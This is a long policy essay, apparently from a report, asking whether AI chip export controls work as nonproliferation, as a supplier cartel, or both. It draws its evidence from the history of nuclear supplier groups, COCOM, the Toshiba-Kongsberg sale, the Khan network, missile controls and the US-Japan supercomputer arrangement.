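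In March 2026 the press reported on a draft BIS rule for buyers seeking more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A buyer would have needed security assurances from its government and would also have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI, which would have done nothing to make a data centre safer. BIS withdrew the draft within days. Fudan University's analysts conclude that the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents", meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow. Saif Khan, a former Biden security official, worried that officials meant to use such broad licensing as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". His criticism carries more weight because he agreed that the rule could help stop the technology from spreading.

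India made a similar charge against the nuclear order. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He objected that the five recognised nuclear powers kept their own arsenals while denying others the same security. The charge is in some ways stronger against a chip club, because the NPT at least commits the five to negotiate on disarmament, and the AI leaders have promised nothing equivalent. India, whose chip imports the Diffusion Rule would have capped, has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, perhaps because it valued a place in the group more than the objection.

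### Who gains when the sellers lose

Defenders of the controls reply that cartels restrict supply to make money, whereas chip controls cost the sellers money. The American rules limit where Nvidia's chips may go, not how many it may produce. When news of the draft rule broke, Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent and AMD's 2 per cent, according to Fudan University. Falls of that size are common, but the industry has also lobbied against controls, whereas members of a producers' cartel would ask for tighter limits. Nvidia fought the Diffusion Rule, and the American semiconductor industry association opposes a bill to build location tracking into chips.

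The reply works against the idea of an OPEC for chips, but less well against the theory of raising rivals' costs, because the company that gives up sales need not be the one that gains. Salop and Scheffman describe a dominant firm that buys one of its suppliers and then charges its competitors more for what that supplier makes. The supplier's profits fall, but the dominant firm's profits rise by more. In AI, Nvidia would lose Chinese orders while American developers and cloud companies faced weaker competitors. As long as chips are scarce, some of those that China cannot buy also go to American customers. The proposed GAIN AI Act would make this preference explicit by requiring chipmakers to meet domestic demand before exporting any chip with a TPP above 4,800. British and Japanese buyers would have to wait along with other foreign customers.

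The gain could also be political. A government might let its chipmakers lose billions in sales to keep a military advantage, or to make other countries depend on its approval. No company's accounts would show that benefit, so the cartel view is hard to test by looking at profits. Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with Chinese developers, so its position is consistent with both a fear of catastrophe and a wish for weaker rivals. Nvidia's opposition is consistent with both motives for the controls too, since it loses sales whether they are meant to prevent catastrophe or to weaken rivals.

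The theory has more trouble explaining why other governments would join. The dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's example owns the supplier, so it gets back what the supplier loses. The Netherlands would lose sales of ASML's machines and South Korea would lose sales of memory, but most of the leading developers that would benefit are American. Private cartels have solved this problem with side payments. Levenstein and Suslow report that Japanese construction companies that won rigged auctions paid "cooperation money" to the losers. The American licence exception similarly gives countries with equivalent controls a modest benefit, but the Dutch have still resisted the MATCH Act. If the purpose is to protect the American lead, Washington will have to offer its partners more or compel them.

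## The case that it would be both: collusion as the means of nonproliferation

Nuclear suppliers had to pay or compel reluctant partners in the 1970s. France wanted to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, which would have extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 1975 American diplomats got France to promise to withdraw the offer if it was compensated, according to Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Cartels also compensate sellers for orders they give up, but the purpose here was to keep South Korea from building a bomb.

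Several writers on nuclear trade conclude from cases like this that nonproliferation may require suppliers to collude. Sellers who compete freely are tempted to win orders by asking buyers fewer questions, and sooner or later one of them sells something dangerous. To prevent that, suppliers have to agree not to compete on safeguards. Some of the writers would rely on the great powers to pressure any supplier that breaks the agreement, while others would give suppliers a financial reason to keep it.

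### Sharing out the reactor market

After the oil crisis of 1973, a growing number of industrial countries competed to export nuclear technology, and some began to sell complete fuel cycles, including the plants that make bomb material. Baker (1976), in *Monopoly or cartel*, considered how to stop them from undercutting one another on safeguards. A monopoly had never been possible, even for the United States. A cartel might suit the industry better, because it would make the suppliers' business more predictable. It could also control exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, so that a country determined to get a bomb would have to spend more to develop its own. Baker expected strong political objections and saw some risk that countries would respond to a cartel by developing their own plants.

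The same year, Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed more specifically that the supplier states share out the world's reactor orders, so that no seller would need to relax its safeguards to win one. A West German manufacturer that could count on its share, for example, would have no reason to sweeten its bid with a reprocessing plant. Stigler had recommended fixed market shares to ordinary cartels as the best protection against secret discounts, and a lax inspection clause was the equivalent of such a discount in the reactor trade.

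Market-sharing would probably have made countries that wanted only electricity help pay for the suppliers' restraint, because sellers with guaranteed orders have less reason to keep prices down. The nuclear suppliers never adopted the idea.

### A cartel that depends on a bargain

Some political scientists see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel that the United States and the Soviet Union imposed on everyone else. Others see it as a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two views in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of what states will do given what they expect of one another.

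On this account, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one in which they and all their neighbours have the bomb. These states comply willingly as long as they expect others to comply. A few want the bomb regardless, and someone has to stop them. The superpowers can coerce a handful of states but not dozens, so enforcement is possible only because most states comply under the bargain. Their compliance also depends on enforcement, because no government wants to keep its promise while the country next door builds a weapon.

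The superpowers had to act together, partly to share the burden and partly because each feared that the other would exploit its restraint. Elisabeth Roehrlich reports in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), that Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted to the disadvantage of certain states. The collusion began late because, well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. Then France became a difficult ally for Washington and China for Moscow, and both superpowers decided that preventing further cases was worth the effort.

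Coe and Vaynman test the model against archival documents and a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The reactions fit the model's predictions, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

The superpowers gained mainly a strategic advantage from colluding, because it kept their allies dependent and limited the number of nuclear-armed states they faced. A chip club modeled on this arrangement would need to offer terms that most outsiders could accept, because its members could not police every outsider. O'Keefe's plan to share the benefits of safe AI is an attempt at such terms, but the American chip rules contain nothing similar.

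### Buyers who play sellers off against each other

Gheorghe argues that a country that wants a bomb, or the ability to build one quickly, can invite several suppliers to bid and let each know about the others. With ten suppliers, it could choose from 210 different groups of four. A seller who fears losing the order may cut the price, offer a larger reactor that produces more plutonium, or ask for fewer inspections. Even when the buyer negotiates with only one supplier, that supplier faces the same pressure because it knows the buyer has alternatives.

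India skilfully played suppliers against one another in the 1950s. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could provide. They also told the British enough about a French reactor offer to make them fear falling behind, and Britain supplied the designs for India's first research reactor on better terms than France had offered. An American firm helped with India's first reprocessing plant. By 1964 India was producing plutonium, and the American technology later proved essential to its 1974 test.

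Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they want to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small and can press suppliers to form a cartel. In the cartel she describes, suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, but still compete to sell reactors. She argues that other methods fail without the cartel, because a state under sanctions can still buy from a willing seller, and a state whose plant has been bombed can buy another.

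The great powers' success depends on how many of them there are and how intense their military rivalry is. A single dominant power has no equal to coordinate with and can pressure any supplier. Two powers can each police their own allies if their rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate. With three or more, agreement is harder and each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

To test this, Gheorghe identified who supplied each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from twenty archives. She compared the trade with the spread of weapons in three periods. The rates in the last column come from dividing her counts.

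| Period | Great powers | Control she expects | New nuclear-armed states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | Weak | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | Strong | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | 1 | 0.4 |

In the last period, South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and North Korea acquired its own, so the number of nuclear-armed states stayed at nine. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, largely unrestricted before 1975, also fell steeply.

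South Korea shows how the change worked. It began seeking the means to build a bomb in 1969, when the Nixon administration announced that allies would have to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for the reprocessing plant. Washington first offered a multinational reprocessing centre as a substitute, but Seoul saw this as another chance to play suppliers off against each other, so American officials turned to the suppliers. They won over France and got Canada to threaten to withhold its reactors. They also told Seoul that it could lose American funding for reactors it had already ordered. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had abandoned the effort by 1981.

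Romania is a less clear case. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, also wanted the option of a bomb, and in the late 1960s his officials negotiated with at least seven countries. Canada's state reactor company put together such a generous package that its director general asked, "Are we that desperate?!" But in 1978, three years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group first met, a French firm sold Romania shielded chambers in which technicians could recover plutonium from spent fuel. The French offer was much cheaper than the American one and came with less intrusive inspections. Romania extracted plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe stresses that it couldn't buy the larger plant it needed and turned to a purely civilian programme after Ceaușescu fell. Even so, a French firm had undercut an American one on safeguards, which the cartel was supposed to prevent.

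### When a supplier would refuse to sell

An illustration with invented numbers shows how fear and profit could work together. Suppose a supplier gains *g* from a forbidden sale and bears harm *h* from it, perhaps because it will have to face a newly armed state. Membership of the club brings it an income of *R* a year. If the other members catch it selling, it loses that income for ever, starting next year. It values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, so the loss is worth

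dR + d²R + d³R + … = dR/(1 − d)

and the supplier refrains if

g − h ≤ dR/(1 − d)

With g = 10, h = 4 and d = 0.8, the sale is worth 6 after subtracting the harm, and the lost income is worth 4R. The supplier refrains if R is 2, because it would give up 8 to gain 6, but sells if R is 1, because it would give up only 4.

At R = 2, neither the harm nor the lost club income would be enough alone to stop a supplier from selling. The sale is worth 10 to the supplier, which is more than the 4 in harm it would bear or the 8 in club income it would lose. Together these losses come to 12, so the supplier refuses. A club could therefore be both a cartel and a nonproliferation measure. Most of the harm from a dangerous sale falls on other countries, but the income from a closed market would give the seller a reason to act as if more of that harm fell at home.

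If *h* exceeds *g*, a supplier will refuse the sale without any income from the club. For example, a government that seriously expects the buyer to threaten its own cities will refuse whether or not it belongs to a club. So the argument for paying members to refrain applies only to sales that a supplier considers somewhat dangerous but still worth making.

The calculation also assumes that the other members detect every forbidden sale. If they detect only half, the expected loss at R = 2 falls from 8 to 4 and the supplier sells. They would have to detect at least three-quarters to deter it.

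When R is 1, the supplier needs 2 more to have a reason to refrain. A powerful member could make up the difference by paying it 2 or by threatening a penalty of 2. Both methods came up with France, which asked for compensation and came under heavy American pressure.

Patience makes the agreement easier to enforce but possibly harder to reach. In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states first bargain over terms and then decide repeatedly whether to keep the agreement. The more they value the future, the more they lose by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they expect to live with them for a long time. A Dutch government that expected a chip club to last for decades might reasonably delay joining until Washington offered a larger share of the benefits.

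The nuclear suppliers' own fear of proliferation and American pressure probably did more to restrain them than income from the club. The group had no procedure for punishing an improper sale, so a member that broke the rules could expect to keep most of its trade. Ribicoff's idea that the profits of safe trade could compensate suppliers for refusing dangerous trade therefore remains largely untested in the nuclear field.

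### Other explanations of the nuclear record

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the 2017 forum, disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of why the superpowers began to collude, doubting that French or Chinese behaviour was the main cause. Once the Soviet Union could strike American territory, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and for Moscow that meant above all keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. In his view, the agreement on nonproliferation was partly a result of this wider settlement. His criticism is persuasive about motives, but it does not refute the mechanism, because two rivals still acted together to restrain third countries.

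His stronger objection is that both superpowers made exceptions when they had more urgent concerns. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because West Germany was no longer a concern and partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said then that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Pakistan became one of the two states that acquired the bomb during Gheorghe's period of strong control.

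South Korea was an important ally too, and the United States stopped it anyway, so the great powers do not exempt every friend. But their decisions depended on what else they wanted from the buyer at the time, and a model that divides states into willing compliers and holdouts leaves this out. Members of a chip club would presumably be tempted to make exceptions too, for instance if they needed a buyer's oil or military bases.

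Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's article, offers two simpler explanations for the decline in nuclear sales. One is the growth of the treaty system, which came to include nuclear-weapon-free zones, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests and a 2004 Security Council resolution requiring every country to adopt export controls. The other is that suppliers learned more about the risk. The United States promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s without fully understanding the danger, and India's nuclear test shocked suppliers into greater caution.

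In the illustration, learning raises *h*, the harm that a supplier expects from a sale. If *h* rose enough after 1974, the suppliers would have stopped selling without any collusion. This may well be true of the United States, which had supplied India's reprocessing technology. It fits France less well, because the Ford administration was still pressing France to drop reprocessing sales to South Korea and Pakistan in August 1976, more than two years after India's explosion. Most plausibly, learning made Washington want a cartel, and Washington then pressed less worried suppliers into joining.

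The treaty system is harder to rule out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only five years before the suppliers began to meet, and its membership grew over the same decades as the suppliers' rules became stronger. Gheorghe counts twelve states in the late 1970s that had, or were seeking, the means to build a bomb, and by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still seeking them. Either fewer willing sellers or fewer governments wanting a bomb could explain that decline.

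Her counts of new nuclear states are also too small to settle much. If new nuclear states had appeared at random over the 70 years from 1945 to 2014, each of the ten would have had a 30 in 70 chance of falling in the first period, and at least seven would have done so about 8 per cent of the time. The United States and Britain arguably don't belong in the test, because Gheorghe does not list either among the countries whose weapons programmes the nuclear market helped. Five of the remaining eight fall in the first period, and at least five would do so by chance about 22 per cent of the time.

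The count also depends on where the periods are divided. Gheorghe says that superpower rivalry began to ease in the late 1960s, but her first period runs to 1974, which includes India's test. If the period of milder rivalry began in 1970, the count would be six before and three after. The archival cases are better evidence than the totals because they show officials changing particular offers in response to competitors and pressure.

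The suppliers also may not have formed a cartel in her sense, in which any one member can block a sale. COCOM had that rule for its most sensitive goods, but each nuclear supplier makes its own licensing decisions. She calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group highly effective from 1975, while Stewart's archival history describes it as unfinished until the 1990s. South Korea gave up mainly because the United States threatened or persuaded everyone involved. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of nonproliferation largely to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, together with a domestic political consensus that made American commitments credible. If they are right, the suppliers' agreement mattered less than the strength of the United States.

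The best test is Gheorghe's forecast that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia will weaken the suppliers' cartel and lead more states to acquire the bomb. In her later book, *Market of Doom*, she warns that the competitive conditions of the early Cold War are returning. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) also describes great-power competition as eroding the system. If suppliers are cautious simply because they have learned from experience, they should stay cautious despite the rivalry. In 2020, Early estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to find out. The forecast implies that a chip agreement between Washington and Beijing would be hard to sustain under present conditions, even if both feared the same terrorists.

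### What each view predicts

We can judge whether a supplier group is a nonproliferation club, a cartel, or both by what its members would do when the two motives conflict. All three kinds of group would refuse North Korea a reactor or a chip, so that refusal does little to distinguish them. Admitting a competitor that accepts the rules is evidence against a pure cartel, which would lose by it. If members keep refusing a harmless buyer that has met every safety condition, that is evidence against a pure nonproliferation club, since such a club would gain nothing from the refusal.

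For the combined view, the table assumes that members earn enough from permitted trade to make up for the dangerous sales they refuse. The last row is the least reliable for telling the three kinds of club apart, because all three might drop a control once buyers can get the item elsewhere. The reason a club lifts a control therefore matters more than the date.

| | Nonproliferation | Cartel | Both |
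|---|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | Buyers likely to misuse the technology, whether or not they compete with members | Capable challengers, whether or not they are dangerous | Dangerous buyers and those that reject the common terms, including some allies |
| What is listed | Items that add substantially to a dangerous capability | Items that protect members' lead, even if harmless | Dangerous items, with a profitable trade in the rest |
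| Who gets exemptions | Any buyer that meets the safety conditions | Buyers that pose no competition, or that pay in money or concessions | Buyers that accept the terms, and a few that members need for other reasons |
| How rival suppliers are treated | Members admit any that adopt the controls | Members try to stop them from producing | Members bring them in with a share of the trade or other payment, and penalise those that stay out |
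| When controls are lifted | When the item is no longer dangerous, or control no longer prevents its spread | When challengers have caught up, or offer more than the lead is worth | When the danger passes, or when membership no longer pays enough to prevent undercutting |

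## Did earlier supplier groups keep technology from spreading?

The nonproliferation, cartel and combined views all assume that a supplier group can keep a technology from some buyers, which sceptics doubt. A club does little for nonproliferation if buyers get the goods anyway, and it won't last as a cartel if its members cheat and quarrel. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) makes this argument from the history of COCOM and advises Washington not to found a successor. In their account, the list of controlled goods kept growing, the Soviet Union obtained much of what was on it, and enforcement divided the allies.

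A club that fails to stop a buyer may still delay the buyer, or just make the technology more expensive to get. To judge any of these effects, we need some idea of what the buyer would have achieved in an open market.

### Three lessons from COCOM

COCOM's members meant to embargo only military technology, but armies draw on the whole economy. In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued that controls should focus on know-how, the ability to design and make advanced products. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including sensors, software and underwater systems. Know-how is harder to classify as civilian or military than finished products are, so this approach extended controls to much more trade. The task force thought that even widespread commercial use of computers should be controlled, because it improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness"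 for advanced technology.

Political pressure also lengthened the list. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Members of Congress publicised cases in which trade seemed to have helped the Soviet army. In one, trucks from the Kama River plant, which was built with Western equipment, carried troops into Afghanistan. An official who took an item off the list risked blame for the next scandal. But every addition gave more exporters a reason to cheat and allied governments more reason to doubt that the items mattered. Lind and Mastanduno see the same growth in the American controls on China, which Biden's officials first described as a high fence around a "small yard".

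Their second lesson is that controlled technology still gets through. The Soviet Union got much of what it wanted through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries, and fell behind mainly because its economy made poor use of what it got. They argue that China is also trying hard to evade controls, but learns far more from the technology it obtains. It built its solar industry partly with Australian expertise and Californian venture capital, and now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's exports of solar cells.

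The third lesson is that allies can disagree over export controls even when conditions favour cooperation. Most of COCOM's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 per cent of their total trade. Yet after Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts.

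Conditions are worse for a club against China. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can withhold minerals that their industries need. The Dutch and the Germans face no direct military threat from China. Lind and Mastanduno expect that a formal club would force such countries to choose sides and that some, perhaps including South Korea, would decline to join.

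COCOM's history supports the first two lessons better than the third. It offers much stronger evidence that technology leaks out of a club than that the club itself falls apart. The committee outlived the pipeline quarrel by more than a decade and lasted 45 years, compared with about five for the average private cartel. Its members closed it because the Soviet bloc had collapsed, not because cheating had destroyed it.

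### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

In COCOM's best-known breach, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that COCOM clearly prohibited. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment, which the French government defended as only "slightly above" COCOM's limits.

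According to Galeev and Sastry, Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and its Japanese counterpart registered the machines as older models not on COCOM's lists. The sellers used no shell companies or third countries, and they kept updating and tuning the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987.

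*Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that the sale was worth $17 million and that the Pentagon estimated the cost of compensating for it at $30 billion. The distance at which American forces could detect a Soviet submarine supposedly fell from 100 miles to about five. The machines probably don't explain the whole change, since engines, pumps and hulls also make noise, and the Pentagon had an interest in a high cost estimate. But the propellers were more sophisticated than anything Soviet industry had produced before, which suggests that the embargo on such machines had been holding the Soviet navy back until the sale violated it.

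The United States imposed sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and restricted imports from Toshiba. Galeev and Sastry know of no other breach that drew a strong American response, even though semiconductor smuggling in the late 1970s and a computer diversion in 1983 directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. They attribute the severity partly to how brazen the sale was and partly to American anxiety about Japanese competition. A company considering a breach in 1980 would have had little reason to expect punishment.

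### How much of the Soviet lag came from COCOM?

The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s it had about 1,000 agents working worldwide, some 60 of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, some of it by open means. COCOM did not keep these goods out, but it made them harder to get, because the Soviet Union had to run a worldwide spying operation for things it might otherwise have bought.

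The members themselves allowed many controlled exports, granting thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. American and West German companies also helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated, from papers taken out of Directorate T, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates don't fit together well, because if the lead had shrunk steadily, it would still have been about nine years in 1978. Both also came from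 a department that wanted strict controls.

Even a reliable figure for the lead wouldn't show how much of it to credit to COCOM. For a country that copies, roughly,

lag = time to obtain the technology + time to bring it into production

An embargo mainly lengthens the time a country takes to acquire a technology, while Soviet central planning lengthened the time factories took to put it into use. As an invented example, if the embargo added two years and Soviet factories needed six, the Soviet Union would be eight years behind with the embargo and six without it. A country whose factories needed only one year would be three years behind with the embargo and one without it, so the embargo would account for most of its lag, but the lag would be short.

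Plenty of evidence shows that the second part was long. Soviet managers risked missing their quotas when they installed new technology. Managers of one chemical plant made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and the number of turns. According to Galeev and Sastry, Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to another.

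Lind and Mastanduno treat Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports as authoritative. Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress. Galeev and Sastry go further, judging that COCOM in effect worked despite the leaks they describe. On this evidence, COCOM most likely added a few years to a larger lag that the Soviet Union caused itself.

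### Centrifuges built at home

The nuclear suppliers had an easier task in one way, because they had to keep smaller states from a fixed capability, making bomb material, rather than keep a superpower behind as the technology advanced. Even so, Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that they have lost control of that capability. He thinks nearly all states can now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers could restrict. The centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope used in bombs.

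Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied 21 centrifuge programmes. The study included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, he told MIT News' *3 Questions*. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Australia's programme began with two engineers and had at most six researchers on the centrifuge during its first three years. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group was getting organised. The basic design had hardly changed since the 1960s, but ordinary manufacturing had become good enough to produce it.

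Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive show that in 1960 the American secretary of state and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to get European allies to agree to keep new centrifuge research secret and under export control. That July, the University of Virginia issued a report describing a simple centrifuge design by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union. Even suppliers that refuse to sell a machine can't easily recall a published report, and copies of this one circulated. The head of Iraq's programme later claimed to have got his from an Italian on the original distribution list.

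Lisa Langdon Koch judges supply controls more favourably in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), finding that they slowed and frustrated nuclear programmes. Her finding is compatible with much of Kemp's, because he mainly asks whether a state could eventually build a centrifuge, while she asks how controls affect a programme in the meantime. Kemp also accepts that controls still help against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He adds that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had institutions too weak to run a research programme, so obstacles to buying equipment made their difficulties worse.

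The countries that Kemp counts as developing centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, rich industrial states that never built a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* concludes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, which caused more alarm, could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable foreign purchases. Kemp could reply that they bought parts because buying was quicker, not because they had no alternative, and their purchases are consistent with either explanation. But if they did need imports, supply controls had the most effect on the states that caused the most alarm.

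What would have happened without controls is even harder to establish, because the most successful cases may be those in which no weapons programme ever began. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, makes this point about American sanctions. A government that would give in to sanctions has a good reason never to start a programme, so the programmes we can observe belong disproportionately to governments that are willing to endure sanctions. Counting how many of those programmes stopped therefore understates the effect of sanctions. The same could be true of supply controls, if some governments gave up the idea of a programme because equipment was hard to buy.

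Kemp argues that most states that could build a bomb haven't because they seem satisfied with having the option, and value their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than a weapon. If so, governments' preferences explain more of the fall in new nuclear states that Gheorghe counts after 1975 than suppliers' refusals do. Quite possibly both are right about different countries. Suppliers' refusals may have been necessary to keep Libya from getting a bomb, but they weren't necessary in Sweden's case.

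### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network is a problem for both sides of this argument. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry in the 1970s and took designs home. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2004 Khan admitted running a ring that supplied at least three countries, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*.

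Braun and Chyba call this kind of trade second-tier proliferation. Countries that the established suppliers had tried to keep from getting the technology were now selling it to one another, with help from workshops and middlemen in places such as Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey. An agreement among the main suppliers can restrain these sellers only by cutting off the parts and tools they still have to buy from members.

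Khan's network sold sensitive equipment for years despite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is a problem for defenders of supply controls. But its customers paid a great deal for equipment Kemp thinks they could have made themselves, which is a problem for his view. The most informative case is Libya, which bought centrifuge equipment from Khan and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. On an open market, it could have ordered a complete plant along with foreign engineers to run it, much as India got American help with its first reprocessing plant. A smuggler could deliver parts, but not years of open technical support. So the controls probably delayed Libya considerably, even though they failed to keep the equipment out. Pakistan had capable engineers of its own, so the controls mainly made its programme more expensive.

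### Missiles with and without an outside supplier

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on a ballistic missile called the Condor II, which was supposed to carry about half a tonne roughly 1,000 kilometres. They depended on companies in western Europe for much of the technology. After the Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, European governments came under pressure to stop that help, and the project ended in the early 1990s without a deployed missile. Argentina joined the regime in 1993.

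Among the missile cases, this is about the closest to prevention, but the regime's export controls were not the only cause. Argentina had returned to civilian government, its economy was in crisis, and President Menem wanted better relations with the United States, which pressed him to abandon the missile. A shortage of parts made the project slower and more expensive, and so easier to give up. With willing suppliers, Argentina might have continued it for longer, though American pressure alone might also have ended it.

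North Korea stayed outside the regime and spread missile technology. It copied the Soviet Scud, developed the larger Nodong and sold its technology abroad, where the Nodong became the basis of Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3. Braun and Chyba treat North Korea's links with missile programmes in Iran, Libya and Pakistan as part of the same problem as the nuclear smuggling, because the networks overlapped. The regime's members could keep their own companies from supplying these countries, and probably made the missiles costlier and less advanced, but they could not stop North Korea from selling to them.

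Pollack (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ranks export-control diplomacy and pressure on importers as the two most effective policies against the spread of missiles. He also quotes an assessment that Iran, Syria and North Korea were deploying more missiles and switching from liquid to solid fuel, which makes a missile quicker to launch. Both can be true, because a policy can reduce the number of countries with missile programmes while doing much less to limit the programmes that remain.

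### Where controls worked best

The success of controls depended heavily on how many suppliers there were and whether they belonged to the group. The Condor II missile relied on companies whose governments belonged to the missile regime, while Iran and Pakistan could turn to North Korea. COCOM's members made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted, but a few French sales were enough to lead Toshiba to sell as well. So having few suppliers helps only if all of them keep to the agreement.

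There is hardly any evidence of the Wassenaar Arrangement denying technology to buyers, since any member may sell what another has refused. Lind and Mastanduno point out that extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on its list. But the Netherlands decided on its own to withhold them from China, and could presumably have done so without Wassenaar. The common list may still have made the decision easier to write into law.

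Controls were also more effective against buyers who could not replace what they were refused. Libya had money but not the institutions to run a research programme. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and a large industry, but was bad at turning acquired technology into products. Countries that built their own centrifuges could do without suppliers. China has a far stronger civilian industry than any of the clubs' earlier targets, so this part of the record is discouraging for a chip club.

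Rapid technical change helps a club that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because a copied machine is out of date by the time the rival can produce it. Soviet electronics had this problem throughout the Cold War. But technical change can hurt a club that wants to keep a fixed capability from spreading, because it can make that capability easier to acquire. Enriching uranium once took enormous plants that few countries could build, until the centrifuge and gradual improvements in manufacturing made it feasible for more of them.

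RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* applies similar reasoning to AI. As the cost of acquiring a capability falls, more actors find it worth having, and a control regime may eventually be unable to sustain the enforcement required. By Kemp's dates, the nuclear suppliers had between 10 and 30 years from Zippe's report to the end of the technical barrier. A club that controlled chips would probably have much less time if the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as fast as it has.

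## Have controls on computing hardware slowed their targets?

The closest precedent for a chip club is the Supercomputer Control Regime, a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan on common conditions for exporting supercomputers. It is the closest because it controlled computing power itself and had very few suppliers. By the early 1980s Japanese companies were competing with American ones in supercomputers, and the two countries together made nearly all of the world's most powerful machines.

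### The arrangement between Washington and Tokyo

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that for the first seven years, the US and Japanese governments coordinated exports of the ten or so most powerful computers, which they listed by name. The controls also covered any new machine that exceeded 100 Mflops (100 million floating-point operations per second). The governments did not publish the terms, and the US Commerce Department settled the conditions of each sale informally with the manufacturer. American companies came to think that the department's decisions were arbitrary and that the Japanese government was holding their Japanese competitors to a lower standard. Members of a cartel similarly worry that other members are giving secret discounts.

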